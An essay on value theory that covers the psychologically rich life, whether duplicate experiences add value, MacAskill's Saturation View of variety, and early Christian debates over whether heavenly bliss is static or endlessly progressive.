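Psychologists have mostly described a good life as either happy or meaningful. Besser and Oishi (2020), in *The psychologically rich life*, propose a third kind, full of experiences that engage the mind. These are typically varied and unexpected, and they change how a person sees things. One student went to a professional wrestling show expecting silly fake fights. She laughed, felt outraged, winced at the falls, and came home with a different opinion of wrestlers. Besser and Oishi think such experiences are good for a person even when they are neither pleasant nor meaningful, and even if she didn't want them beforehand.

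Besser and Oishi value the engagement a new experience can bring, so they don't count every new experience. Another student saw a man studying shirtless in the lounge of her apartment building for no obvious reason. It was new to her and slightly mysterious, but it didn't engage her, so it didn't make her life richer.

To test whether a psychologically rich life is distinct from a happy or meaningful one, Besser and Oishi asked 583 college students how well each of fifteen words, such as "comfortable", "purposeful" and "interesting", described their lives. A statistical model that sorted the words into three groups fitted the answers much better than models with one or two groups. They conclude that some students led happy lives, others meaningful ones and others rich ones. That goes too far, because the analysis sorted words, not students, and a student could score highly on all three groups.

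Other studies compared the three more directly:

- Research assistants rated more than a hundred obituaries from the *New York Times*. Lives that seemed richer tended to seem less happy (a correlation of −0.26) and more meaningful (0.37).
- For two weeks, 203 students kept diaries. They felt more satisfied on days with more free time, but their days felt richer when they had less of it. A short trip was the best predictor of a rich day, and a party was the best predictor of a satisfying or meaningful one.
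- After a semester abroad, 43 American students reported richer lives than 100 who had stayed on campus, although the groups had started level. The travellers' satisfaction and sense of meaning hadn't changed.

Oishi and Westgate (2022) add that people in escape rooms found the experience richer when the room seemed harder, whether or not they succeeded, but no happier or more meaningful. Painful feelings can also be part of a rich life. In *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, Oishi and Cha (2026) studied 435 people and found that thrill, compassion and grief were among the emotions most characteristic of such a life.

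The questionnaire used to measure psychological richness may not measure a single thing. In *The Psychologically Rich Life Questionnaire in China*, Zhao, Davey and Wan (2024) gave the standard seventeen questions to 1,794 high school students, and the answers fell into two groups. In *Psychological Richness*, the psychologist Todd Kashdan describes an unpublished reanalysis of the original data that found four or five groups, with the questions about novelty in a group of their own. A high richness score may therefore be a poor measure of how much novelty a person's life contains.

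Researchers asked people in nine countries whether they would choose a happy, meaningful or psychologically rich life if they could have only one. According to Scientific American's *In Defense of the Psychologically Rich Life*, between 49.7% and 69.9% in each country chose the happy life, and between 14.2% and 38.5% chose the meaningful one. The share choosing the psychologically rich life ranged from 6.7% in Singapore to 16.8% in Germany. In a separate study by the same researchers, about 28% of Americans and 35% of Koreans said that undoing their greatest regret would have made their lives psychologically richer.

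People may value richness highly despite the low shares, since someone who values happiness at 10 and richness at 9 will choose the happy life every time. The wording may matter too. A Swedish survey, *Individuals' Assessments of Their Own Wellbeing, Subjective Welfare, and Good Life*, used Oishi's adjectives, which include "eventful, interesting, dramatic and surprising" for the rich life and "stable, simple and comfortable" for the happy one. Someone who would love an interesting life might still reject the rich one because it is also described as dramatic. Researchers would learn more by asking how much happiness people would give up for a certain amount of interest.

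Even if a large share of people had chosen a rich life, that would not have shown that richness is good for everyone. Besser and Oishi treat people's choice of such a life as important evidence that it is a good one. It is some evidence, especially against the view that people want only to feel good. But Kashdan reports the critics' objection that advocates move from "some people value this" to "everyone would benefit from it". He contrasts an adventurer with a monk who has spent decades contentedly in one stone room and, after long thought, wants nothing else. The adventurer's preference is little evidence of what would be good for the monk.

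The critics also point out that war and starvation can be new, intense and perspective-changing. If richness is good even when the experience is painful, a worse illness could be a richer one. Besser and Oishi could reply that an experience can be good in one respect and terrible overall. That is believable for a hard journey, but much less so for the new torture, even though it might permanently change how the victim sees the world.

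All of this research concerns experiences that are new to the person, not to the world. Students who go abroad visit cities that millions of people already know. One of Besser and Oishi's examples is Renee, a Paris concierge in Muriel Barbery's novel *The Elegance of the Hedgehog*, who can't afford to travel and finds richness in old novels such as *Anna Karenina*.

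## Whether a second identical experience adds value

Even if an experience's novelty to the world has no value in itself, repeating the experience could still be a waste. If a second, identical experience adds nothing, a world that repeats itself perfectly stops gaining value. But if the second is worth as much as the first, repetition may be the best use of a society's resources.

### Why adding favours repetition

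Suppose that experience A has a welfare of 10 and costs 2 units of resources, while experience B has a welfare of 12 and costs 3. With 600 units, people can have 300 As, worth 3,000 in total, or 200 Bs, worth 2,400. If they spend x units on A and the rest on B, the total is

5x + 4(600 − x) = 2,400 + x,

so every unit they move from B to A adds 1. Each B is better than each A, but A gives more welfare per unit, so the highest total comes from having nothing but A. The result is a *monoculture*, a world made almost wholly of copies of one kind of life or experience.

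In *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill expects this choice to become practical if digital minds become possible. People could then search for the kind of mind with the most welfare per unit of resources and make as many perfect copies of it as their resources allowed.

The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- The value of the world is the sum of the values of the experiences in it.
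- The three-hundredth A is worth as much as the first.
- Three hundred identical As really are three hundred experiences.
- Every A costs the same. If the price rose above 2.5 units, B would become the better buy.
- One kind of experience gives more welfare per unit than any other. If B cost 2.4 units, any mixture of the two would do equally well.
- How good an experience is depends only on what happens inside it.

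A reader who commented on MacAskill's *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* (2026) questioned whether copying one happy person would produce the highest total value. It would not if relationships are part of what makes a life go well and a friendship with an exact copy of oneself is worth less than other friendships. People might then have to copy a whole community. The reader added that many copies of an improved Earth would not be obviously worse than a more varied world.

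### One experience or two

In *One Self*, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff denies that identical copies have separate experiences. He imagines a mad scientist who puts your brain at one end of a table and a perfect duplicate at the other, and feeds both the same signals. The scientist then swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the duplicate, too fast to disturb either brain's activity. It would be odd to say that you had moved to the other end of the table because a quarter of your brain had. The second, third and fourth swaps are just like the first, so they don't move you either.

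By then your whole brain is at the other end. If the scientist had simply swapped the two whole brains, you would surely have moved with yours. Yet both procedures leave the same matter in the same places, and Zuboff finds it hard to believe that how it got there could decide where you are. He concludes that a single experience was going on in both brains from the start, and that you were never at one end rather than the other.

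He compares an experience to a novel. A bookshop with two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* has only one novel, and the novel is still in the shop if someone burns one copy. But experiences could equally be like readings of a novel, and when two people read the same book at the same speed, there are two readings.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, calls Zuboff's view *Unification* and defends the opposite view, *Duplication*, that two brains in identical states have two experiences. He replies that the swapping example raises a puzzle about persons. Each brain has an experience at every moment, whether or not you have moved from one end to the other, just as someone who has lost track of which of two identical coins is which can still be sure that there are two.

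His own arguments begin with someone about to copy a brain in agony. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so suffering is no reason to object to making it. Torturing a person would also add no pain if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed elsewhere.

Bostrom thinks this may not be far-fetched, because the universe may well be infinite. If it is, chance processes will almost certainly produce every possible state of a human brain somewhere. Under Unification, every possible human experience would then exist whatever anyone did, so nobody could cause a pain or a pleasure. Simple adding has trouble here too, since an infinite amount of pain gets no larger when someone adds another pain. But a believer in Duplication can at least say that one more pain now exists.

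In an infinite universe, Unification would also make it hard to learn anything from observation. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the early universe as about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Somewhere, faulty instruments will show other astronomers 3.1 degrees. Suppose one reading in a million is wrong in this way. Under Duplication, a reading of 2.7 is then 999,999 times as common if the true temperature is 2.7 as if it is 3.1, so the reading is excellent evidence for 2.7. Under Unification, each distinct experience of reading a thermometer exists once whichever temperature is true, so the reading is not evidence for either.

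These arguments show that Unification has implications that are hard to accept, but they don't show that it is false. The argument from pain also depends on a reaction that some people don't share. A reader of an online essay by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes on philosophy, wrote that torturing fifty copies of one mind is no different from torturing one, because the other forty-nine are only redundant information.

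In any case, Unification would do little for people who want a varied world. MacAskill points out that it gives no value to an exact copy but full value to a copy with one trivial difference, such as the shade of an object in the background. With 600 units, people could have 300 As that differed only in the colour of a curtain, and the total would again be 3,000.

### The insulated wire

If two identical brains have two experiences, there must be some point at which copying a mind produces the second one. Bostrom looks for it by assuming that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagining one made of copper wire that runs a mind and its simulated surroundings. He then divides the computer in four steps, which he illustrates with a single wire:

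1. Current flows along the wire.
2. Someone imagines a plane running down the middle of the wire. No current crosses it.
3. Someone puts a thin sheet of insulation where the imaginary plane was.
4. Someone cuts through the insulation and moves the two halves far apart.

Once every part of the computer has been split this way, there are two computers and, according to Duplication, two minds. Imagining a plane can't create a mind, and neither can moving apart two halves that already work independently. So the second mind must appear at step 3, when the insulation is added. But the insulation doesn't stop any current that was actually flowing. It changes only what would happen if part of the wire were blocked. Before, current blocked in the upper half would have gone round through the lower half, and now it can't.

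Step 3 can also happen gradually. If a builder insulates one component at a time, larger and larger parts of the experience come to exist twice. The builder could instead put a thin, leaky sheet through the whole machine and slowly thicken it, making signals less and less likely to cross. No part of the experience would then double before the rest. Bostrom concludes that the number of experiences can itself be a fraction, such as 1.78.

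Bostrom thinks that a single computer made of unreliable parts raises the same problem. Suppose each part gives the right output only 99% of the time, and on one lucky run they all get everything right. If the parts had been perfectly reliable, there would have been one mind. If their outputs had been purely random, the machine would have mimicked the program only by accident, and there would have been no mind. Bostrom finds a sharp cut-off between these cases implausible, so he suggests that some machines would have 0.85 of a mind. Such a mind would notice nothing unusual. If the quantity of a pain fell from 1 unit to 0.3, it would hurt exactly as much as before. There would be less pain only in the sense that there is less when one person suffers instead of two.

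One could say instead that there is no fact about how many minds such a machine has, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. Bostrom replies that fractions could then let people describe these cases more precisely. Even if so, this wouldn't show that 0.85 of a pain matters 0.85 times as much.

In this idealised computer, the strength of the current makes no difference to the calculation, so someone could also split each wire into ten insulated strands and have ten minds for roughly the same copper and electricity. Experience A would then need 0.2 units instead of 2, and the same 600 units would produce a total of 30,000. Anyone who accepts both Duplication and additive value has to say that a few sheets of insulation, which none of the minds can feel, have made the world ten times better.

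### Two experiences worth less than double

Someone can accept that there are ten minds and still deny that they are worth ten times as much as one. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai imagines that all of humanity lives in a computer simulation, one of a hundred identical simulations running on separate machines. The organisation running them is almost out of money. It can shut down ninety-nine and keep the last one going until the universe ends, or take a gamble with a 1% chance of saving all hundred and a 99% chance of losing them all.

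Either way, the average number of survivors is one, so someone who adds up the value of the copies will be indifferent. Dai would choose to save one for certain and guesses that most people would too. In the discussion below the essay, Dai asks whether this preference comes only from a partial belief in Unification. It might instead reflect an ethical view that two identical streams of experience are not twice as valuable as one. The table compares the views, using the square root of the number of copies as an example of this ethical view.

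| View | Value of 100 copies | Save one for certain | Gamble on saving all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experiences, worth double | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Two experiences, worth less than double | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Only one experience | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

However, the preference for saving one may have nothing to do with the simulations being identical. Suppose the hundred simulations contained a hundred completely different civilisations, all equally happy. Many people would still rather save one for certain than accept a 99% chance that nobody survives.

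The reader who called tortured copies redundant information also offers a case that avoids this problem because it involves no gamble. Nine identical copies of Bob and one Alice all have equally good lives, and eight of the ten have to die. The reader thinks people would kill eight Bobs rather than choose at random. If copies are worth as much as anyone else, it makes no difference which two survive. Under the square-root rule, Alice and one Bob are together worth 2, while two Bobs are worth about 1.4.

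This is better evidence that copies are worth less than double, though a Bob could reasonably object to dying because someone else is like him. The discount is also harder to accept for pain, because the same rule would make torturing a hundred identical people only ten times as bad as torturing one.

### Oysters, muzak and potatoes

Adding up value also favours repetition within a single life. In the second volume of *The Nature of Existence* (1927), the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart compared an excellent life with an "oyster-like" one that had very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. He concluded that the oyster-like life would be worth more if it lasted long enough. He expected some moralists to find this conclusion repugnant, but he accepted it.

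Crisp (1997), in a guide to Mill's *Utilitarianism*, imagines a soul waiting to be born that can choose between two lives. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be cheerful and successful and die at seventy-seven. The other is the life of an oyster, which can last as long as the soul likes. The oyster's only pleasure is like floating very drunk in a warm bath, and it enjoys this as much the ten-millionth time as the first. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. By that measure, if an hour of Haydn's life is a thousand times as pleasant as an hour of the oyster's, the oyster's total pleasure overtakes Haydn's after 77,000 years.

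Many people would choose Haydn's life however long the oyster lived. Crisp explains that Mill tried to account for this by arguing that people who know both kinds of pleasure wouldn't give up some pleasures for any amount of others. But Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, thinks Mill allows people to trade quality against quantity, as they do with wine, and can still answer Crisp's example.

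In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (2004) describes a similar choice between a Century of Ecstasy and a Drab Eternity. The eternity contains nothing bad, but its only good things are potatoes and muzak, the bland recorded music that shops play. Each day has the same small value, so the total eventually exceeds that of any century. Parfit would still choose the century, because he thinks no amount of the lesser good could be as good for him. But he sees a difficulty with this view, because music ranges fairly smoothly from Mozart through Haydn and many lesser composers to muzak. If no amount of muzak can match Mozart, then somewhere on that scale there must be music that no amount of very slightly worse music can match.

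The oyster's life and the Drab Eternity are both repetitive and poor in quality, so a dislike of them doesn't show that repetition is bad. To separate these features, suppose the oyster has a different faint pleasure every day, such as a new current or temperature. Few people who preferred Haydn's life would change their minds, which suggests that they mainly object to the low quality.

Unification gives an odder reason to choose Haydn's life over the oyster's. Zuboff holds that identical experiences are a single experience, no matter when or where they occur. If every bask is exactly alike, the oyster has only one experience in its whole life, and Haydn's life exceeds that value while he is still an infant. But the slight changes in the water would restore nearly all of the oyster's total, and it is hard to believe that so much value depends on them. Discounting repeated experiences might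 only delay the result. If n identical years are worth as much as √n different ones, the oyster still overtakes Haydn after about 5.9 billion years.

The opposite test uses a life that is repetitive but high in quality. In its essay, Forethought asks whether someone with an extraordinarily long life would rather relive the best possible experience forever or have many different wonderful ones. It stipulates that neither life gets boring and predicts that most people would choose the variety. This tests repetition much better than the oyster does, but the two lives still differ in other ways, since a person who relives one moment can't raise a child or get to know a friend over forty years.

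To remove that difference too, suppose two people live for seventy-seven years and forget everything each night. One has the same perfect afternoon about 28,000 times, and the other has 28,000 different afternoons that are equally good. Some people will still prefer the second life, and they object to repetition itself. But the preference will probably be weaker than before, because in both lives no day can build on an earlier one. That may be much of what people dislike about reliving one moment.

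An unchanging society doesn't have to be like either of these lives. Its people could remember their afternoons, have friends for forty years and write music as good as Haydn's, and no two of them need be exactly alike. Someone who still thinks the society is too repetitive has to object to excellent lives just for being similar.

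## A theory on which variety makes a world better

MacAskill does object to similarity among excellent lives, at least when a world contains an enormous number of them. In April 2026 he published a draft of the *Saturation View*, a theory of value he is developing with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. On this view, each further copy of a good experience makes the world better, but by less than the copy before it.

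### Variety and Homogeneity

Forethought's essay begins with two worlds with equally large populations. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives, and hardly any two of those lives are alike. The best lives are only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, and expects most people to agree.

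Almost every existing theory ranks Homogeneity higher, because its total and average welfare are higher and it is perfectly equal. The ranking follows from two principles that look harmless:

- *Pareto:* if two worlds contain the same people, and the first is better for someone and worse for nobody, the first is better.
- *Anonymity:* if two worlds have the same number of people at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

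Suppose Variety contains three people, with welfare of 8, 9 and 10. By Pareto, raising the first two to 10 while keeping all three as different from one another as before makes the world better. The improved world and Homogeneity both contain three people at 10, so by Anonymity they are equally good. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

MacAskill rejects both principles in this general form and keeps versions that apply only when the worlds compared have the same variety. His restricted Pareto principle still permits the first step of the proof, since raising people's welfare didn't make them more alike. The second step fails because, under Anonymity, only people's welfare levels matter.

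Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, had already defended a similar view with a different case. A spacefaring society plans to fill its colony ships with people grown from frozen embryos. It can use copies of the same million embryos for every ship, or a different million each time, which costs more. Copying produces more colonies and more total welfare, but the colonies stay extremely similar for ever. Livermore stipulates that the colonists don't mind having copies elsewhere and that the extra colonies outweigh any loss of resilience. He still thinks the sameness of the lives counts against copying. His case is a fairer test than Homogeneity in one respect, because each colony contains a million different people and nobody has to befriend copies of herself.

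### Why variety might matter

MacAskill gives four arguments for valuing variety. In the first, he imagines a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything anyone has felt. A different moment would be very slightly better for the same resources, so people produce that one endlessly and nobody ever experiences the first moment. He thinks this would be a tremendous loss. A reader who commented on MacAskill's *The Saturation View: Some Responses* (2026) disagreed, saying they would choose an amazing experience over a slightly less amazing one if they had no memory of having had either.

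The second argument starts from people's preference for a life of many wonderful experiences over one perfect moment relived for ever. MacAskill extends this from lives to worlds with an idea he credits to the philosophers C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare, that to judge a world impartially, a person should imagine living every life in it. In Homogeneity, she would live the same life billions of times. However, people also want some things in their lives to stay the same. Most would rather spend forty years with one spouse than one year with each of forty. If preferences about a life carried over to worlds, the preference for one spouse would be a reason for everyone to marry the same sort of person, which nobody believes.

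The third argument is about art and achievement. MacAskill thinks Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than any replica, and that reaching the South Pole for the first time was worth more than reaching it for the thousandth. If such things lose value with repetition, experiences might too. But as with Monet and his later imitators, people may just be admiring the skill and courage it took to go first.

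MacAskill's last argument is that valuing variety helps with other puzzles, such as the Repugnant Conclusion, Parfit's name for the claim that any world of excellent lives is worse than some enormous world of lives barely worth living. If barely good lives are all rather alike, there is a limit to how much value they can add, and an excellent, varied world can be better than any number of them. This is more a reason to adopt the whole theory, if it works, than evidence that variety is good.

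The idea has a long history and is known as the *principle of plenitude*. MacAskill describes this as the view that a perfectly good God would create many forms of worthwhile life, rather than just the best one, and he traces it to Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz. *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Baum and Owe, 2022) quotes Thomas Aquinas, who wrote that although an angel is better than a stone, two angels are not therefore better than an angel and a stone.

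An all-powerful creator could add a stone without giving up an angel, so plenitude would require no sacrifice. People have limited resources, so each unusual life they create uses some that could have supported a happier one. Aquinas's remark is more useful to MacAskill than the general principle because it includes this trade-off, with the stone taking the second angel's place.

### How the theory scores a world

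MacAskill pictures all possible kinds of experience as a landscape. Each point is a *type*, which covers every quality of an experience except how good it is. These qualities include whether it involves awe or affection, sight or sound, and whether the feeling grows or fades. Similar types lie close together.

A good experience adds *intensity* at its own type and, more weakly, at nearby types. At any point s in the landscape, the intensity is

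I(s) = Σ uᵢ × σ(tᵢ, s),

where uᵢ is the welfare of experience i and tᵢ is its type. The number σ is 1 at the experience's own type and falls to 0 beyond a certain distance.

A *saturation function* φ then turns intensity into value. It rises as intensity rises, but more and more slowly, and never goes above 1. The total good in the world is

∫ C(s) × φ(I(s)) dμ(s),

which adds up the value at every point. C(s) is the most that point s can contribute, and μ measures how large each region is. By default, MacAskill puts suffering through the same steps separately and subtracts the result.

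He compares the landscape to a colour wheel with tiny lamps above it. Each experience sends current to the lamps near its hue, but each lamp has a maximum brightness. People can therefore light the whole wheel only by having many kinds of experience.

The Saturation View doesn't depend on Unification, the claim that identical brains share one experience. On this view, an exact copy adds almost as much value as a copy with a different curtain in the background. Either copy adds nearly as much as the original when there are few like it, and very little when there are far too many.

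### A world with nine kinds of experience

MacAskill illustrates the theory with nine types in a three-by-three grid. The centre cell holds experiences that are barely good or barely bad, with welfare between −0.01 and 0.01. All other experiences belong to the eight outer cells. An outer experience spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. That makes six cells for a type in the middle of a side and four for one in a corner. The saturation function is φ(x) = x/(x + 1), and every cell can contribute up to 1.

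Take a monoculture in the middle of a side, with a total welfare of 18. Each of its six cells gets an intensity of 3 and contributes 3/4, so the world scores 4.5. Now spread the same 18 units evenly over the eight outer types. Each corner cell gets an intensity of 1.3125, each side cell 2.25 and the centre 3.75. The score is

4 × 0.568 + 4 × 0.692 + 0.789 ≈ 5.83.

| Total welfare | Monoculture | Evenly spread |
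|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.175 | 0.176 |
| 18 | 4.50 | 5.83 |
| 1,800 | 5.98 | 8.95 |

Variety makes little difference in the smallest world because φ is nearly linear at low intensity. In the largest, the monoculture is close to its limit of 6, while the varied world has a limit of 9. The varied world passes 6 when its total welfare reaches 20, and beyond that point no monoculture can match it, however much welfare it contains.

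Few people would accept such a steep discount for ordinary numbers of people. MacAskill doesn't intend one, and suggests that a region might need trillions of trillions of trillions of near-copies before it reached half its limit. A world with today's population would then be worth almost exactly the sum of its welfare. But the theory then gives almost no support to the view that a village of a hundred identical people would already be missing something.

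The score also depends on what counts as one item. Suppose that in one world, three people each spend ten years farming, ten sailing and ten studying. In another, all three farm for ten years, then one spends ten years sailing and ten studying, another sails for twenty, and the third studies for twenty. Both worlds contain thirty years of each activity. If the items are experiences, the worlds are equally varied, but if they are whole lives, only the second has any variety. Livermore prefers to count lives because he doubts that anyone can separate a life into single experiences. MacAskill leaves the choice open but leans towards smaller items, usually experiences, though satisfied preferences and achievements could count too.

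### Whether anyone benefits

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better.

MacAskill replies that his claim was always about the pattern of value in a world, and that Thornley's principle would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature beyond what they do for people's welfare. He adds that a person who chooses a varied life makes some of her moments less good than they could have been, and he sees nothing wrong with this if her life as a whole is richer.

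His comparison with a single life is weaker than it looks, because the woman who gives up a slightly better Tuesday herself gets the varied life and can look back on it with pleasure. The case is different for two people in sealed rooms who never learn of each other. In one world, both get a wonderful meal. In another, one gets the meal and the other gets an equally enjoyable massage. On the Saturation View, the second world is very slightly better, but neither person would have any reason to care which world they were in.

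Livermore compares the value of variety to that of equality, which also depends on the world as a whole rather than on how any one life feels. Egalitarians care how welfare is distributed over people, and he also cares how it is distributed over experiences. But making two people more equal usually helps the worse-off one, while adding variety has no such beneficiary, so Thornley's objection is stronger against variety than against equality.

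A related objection is that a person's joy shouldn't matter less because strangers have felt the same. One critic said that if he had a wonderful experience and then learned that a clone had had it the week before, he would still know it had been good. MacAskill can agree, since the experience is just as good for the person who has it, but adds less to the value of the world. He also points out that strangers' experiences affect how much it adds only if they are similar to it. If two groups affect no part of the landscape in common, their combined value is the sum of their separate values.

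Some decisions still depend on facts that nobody could find out. If a distant galaxy is full of people like us, each new human life adds less than it otherwise would. In an infinite universe, every part of the landscape may already be as bright as it can get, in which case nothing anyone did would change the score. MacAskill thinks we may well live in such a universe. He leans towards using an extended number system in which another good experience still adds something, so that curing a disease makes the universe better, though only infinitesimally.

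Valuing rarity can also conflict with treating people equally. Livermore imagines a medicine that can save either the members of a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, uniform one. The value of diversity is a reason to save the small group. He thinks equal respect may outweigh that reason when people are already alive, but not necessarily in decisions about who will be born. MacAskill is reluctant to count whole lives largely because of a similar worry. If he counted them, his theory would favour helping people with very unusual lives over people who were worse off but more typical.

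### Barely good lives and cheap suffering

To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, MacAskill has to assume that barely good experiences can affect only a limited part of the landscape. In the nine-cell model they affect only the centre, so a world containing only such experiences can never score more than 1. Readers of Forethought's essay called this assumption ad hoc. One argued that barely good lives could just as easily be more diverse than excellent ones.

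One of MacAskill's two replies is that the landscape is supposed to represent variety worth having. Deciding which variety is worth having is an ethical judgement, he argues, so the repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion is a legitimate reason to draw the landscape this way. But then avoiding that conclusion doesn't count for much in the theory's favour, because he built the theory to avoid it.

His other reply is that a bicycle ride can be barely enjoyable but a flash of creative insight can't, and he sees no comparable set of experiences that are only ever barely enjoyable. This is plausible for single experiences, but a whole life can contain every kind of joy and enough pain to cancel nearly all of it. Enough lives like that would score higher than many worlds of excellent lives. MacAskill accepts this conclusion because he doesn't find it repugnant.

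Livermore suspects that people reject Parfit's enormous world partly because they picture many identical lives. He asks them to imagine instead that its inhabitants differ from one another as much as people in a small, flourishing world do, but have more setbacks and fewer happy moments. He doubts that it would then be so obvious which world is better. If he is right, people may have less need of a theory that avoids the conclusion that the enormous world is better.

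Suffering is a more serious problem for the theory. If it saturates as happiness does, adding more hardly changes the score once there is a lot of the same kind. Suppose a nine-cell world contains only 1,800 units of suffering, all of one type in the middle of a side. Adding another 18 units of that suffering lowers the score by about 0.0002, and adding a single pleasure worth 0.005 raises it by about 0.005. Adding both therefore counts as an improvement, although the same 18 units would have lowered the score by 4.5 in a world without suffering.

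MacAskill calls this problem "cheap suffering" and considers difficulties of this kind the strongest argument against his view. Setting the limit on badness extremely high would make the problem rarer but not eliminate it. He also dislikes the alternative of limiting goodness but not badness, because a guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering would then be better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss that came with a minuscule chance of some vast number of lives just below the level worth living.

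Livermore takes the unlimited option. He would value variety only among good experiences and count every instance of suffering in full, however common it is. His rule has the advantage that nobody's pain counts for less because others have suffered in the same way. It also avoids the question of whether many kinds of torture are worse than one kind repeated, on which people's judgements are unsteady. MacAskill weakly thinks they are. Baum and Owe tentatively agree but say they struggle to answer. It seems more reasonable to accept a theory that gives too much weight to tiny risks than one that discounts repeated suffering, since discounting makes a victim's torture nearly irrelevant.

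### Variety as a means to something else

Many people who value variety would say that MacAskill values it for the wrong reason. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, reports an argument by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen that society gains when people care intensely about different things. Some cure cancer, others help the homeless, and a few develop strange moral ideas that turn out to be right.

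Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* goes further, arguing that people develop by meeting others who live differently and learn which lives are good by trying them. Nobody can map the valuable experiences in advance, because many have not been discovered yet. MacAskill could answer that his landscape includes every possible experience, whether or not anyone has thought of it, so the theory could be true even if nobody could calculate a score. But he openly adjusts the distances and limits to give results he finds plausible, and someone with different judgements would draw a different map.

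Baum and Owe test whether variety matters apart from its uses by imagining that the universe is about to be destroyed and that people can save one small capsule, which no one will ever open. They would rather put in a cup, a ball and a shoe than three cups. They might prefer this only because they want a better record of human civilisation, so they change the contents to three objects about which nobody knows anything except that they differ. When chance decides what goes in, they still hope for three different things.

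Nobody can learn from the capsule or get bored with it, so usefulness doesn't explain the preference. But the preference is faint, and it could be a collector's habit that persists when collecting no longer serves a purpose. Baum and Owe themselves conclude that diversity may be a weak value beside others. Livermore's colonies are better evidence because they contain people, and neither his theory nor MacAskill's counts variety among mere objects. But someone who feels no regret about the copied colonies isn't making an obvious mistake.

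### Coverage without change

The Cosmos Institute essay supports change more directly than MacAskill's theory does. People who are still finding out what is worth wanting have to keep trying new things. On the Saturation View, value depends on how much of the landscape people have covered by the end, regardless of when they covered it.

Suppose a nine-cell world lasts eight centuries, with 18 units of welfare in each century. Its people could all live in one way throughout, in the cell at the middle of a side. They could live in all eight outer ways at once, in a mixture that never changes. Or they could all live in one way at a time, moving to the next each century.

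| How people live | Score after eight centuries |
|---|---|
| The same single way in every century | 5.76 |
| All eight ways at once, in every century | 8.41 |
| A different single way in each century | 8.41 |

The unchanging mixture and the changing sequence contain the same experiences, so they score the same. In its summary of the theory, Forethought describes the best future as one in which people have "gone exploring" and compares it to a symphony. Both images suggest movement, but under this formula it makes no difference whether different groups explore one after another or all at once.

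The historian Arthur Lovejoy found the same choice in the principle of plenitude. In one version, the universe is always equally full and diverse, while in the other it becomes fuller and more diverse over time. Someone who accepts the Saturation View has no reason to prefer either if both universes end up with the same contents.

The theory does favour change when a world has room for only one way of life at a time. After seven centuries of the same way of life, an eighth adds about 0.03 to the score, while moving to the type on the opposite side of the grid adds about 2.27. A society as varied as the one in the second row has much less to gain from change, because its score is already within one point of the maximum.

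A real society would probably be nowhere near the maximum. MacAskill expects the full landscape to need trillions of trillions of different kinds of experience. He thinks even a joyful and very diverse future would achieve only a small part of the possible value if all its lives were recognisably human. That would give people a reason to keep creating new forms of life for an extremely long time. But they would be completing a collection, so each addition would leave less to do.

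Someone who favours open-ended change might answer that a static world would lack certain experiences, such as the thrill of discovering what nobody has ever known. But MacAskill sorts experiences by their qualities, and an unwitting rediscovery, like many of Ramanujan's, feels the same as a first discovery. A static world could contain any number of such rediscoveries if its people didn't look up the answers. MacAskill could count a first discovery as a separate type only if he counted achievements as well as experiences, as his draft allows, and decided that being first makes an achievement different enough.

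## Whether eternal bliss in heaven is static or progressive

People could in principle fill MacAskill's landscape of experiences, but theologians have long argued about a good that nobody could use up, because it is God. Christians have disagreed since ancient times about whether the people in heaven, whom they call "the blessed", reach a happiness that never changes or keep advancing for ever.

### Souls that have had enough

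Origen, who taught in Alexandria in the early third century, believed that all minds once contemplated God and that nearly all of them turned away. One reason he gave was that they grew sated with contemplation. He compared them to a doctor or a geometer who masters his art, stops practising and gradually loses it. The minds that fell became souls, and in *De Principiis* Origen used the distance each had fallen to explain why some people are quick from birth and others slow.

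If minds could tire of God once, they might do so again in heaven. Scholars can't be sure whether Origen accepted this, because most of his Greek text is lost. Jerome quoted Origen as having no doubt that some creatures will have "gradually fallen away to a lower condition" after ages of perfect blessedness. But in Rufinus's Latin translation, the blessed state lasts forever without change. An editor of the English version on the website Ellopos suspects that Rufinus replaced the passage Jerome quotes with his own text.

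Origen's problem is harder to answer than Williams's. Elina Makropulos ran out of things to want, so an endless supply of new ones might have saved her. But Origen's minds were already enjoying God, the best possible thing, and tired of him anyway. God's greatness therefore can't by itself rule out a second fall, and a theologian who wants to do so also has to explain why minds that enjoy God would never tire of him.

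### Gregory's endless ascent

Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop in what is now Turkey, learned a great deal from Origen but replaced his final rest with a journey that has no end. Scholars call this idea *epektasis*, from a Greek verb that Paul uses when he writes of straining towards what lies ahead. Gregory developed it in *The Life of Moses* (English translation, 1978), which he probably wrote in the early 390s. His argument goes roughly like this:

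- Only its opposite can limit a good thing, as death limits life.
- God is goodness itself and has no opposite. *Imagine That* (2016), an article on Gregory, fills in the reason: nothing outside God limits him, so the opposite would have to be part of God's own nature.
- God's goodness therefore has no limit.
- People who know the good want to share in it, so their desire has no stopping place either.

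Gregory found this idea in the Book of Exodus. Moses has already met God at the burning bush and on Mount Sinai, but he still asks to see God's glory. God tells him that nobody can see his face and live, then puts him in a cleft in the rock and shows him only his back. Gregory thinks God grants the request by refusing it, because to see God is "never to be satisfied in the desire to see him". On his reading, Moses sees God's back because he is following God.

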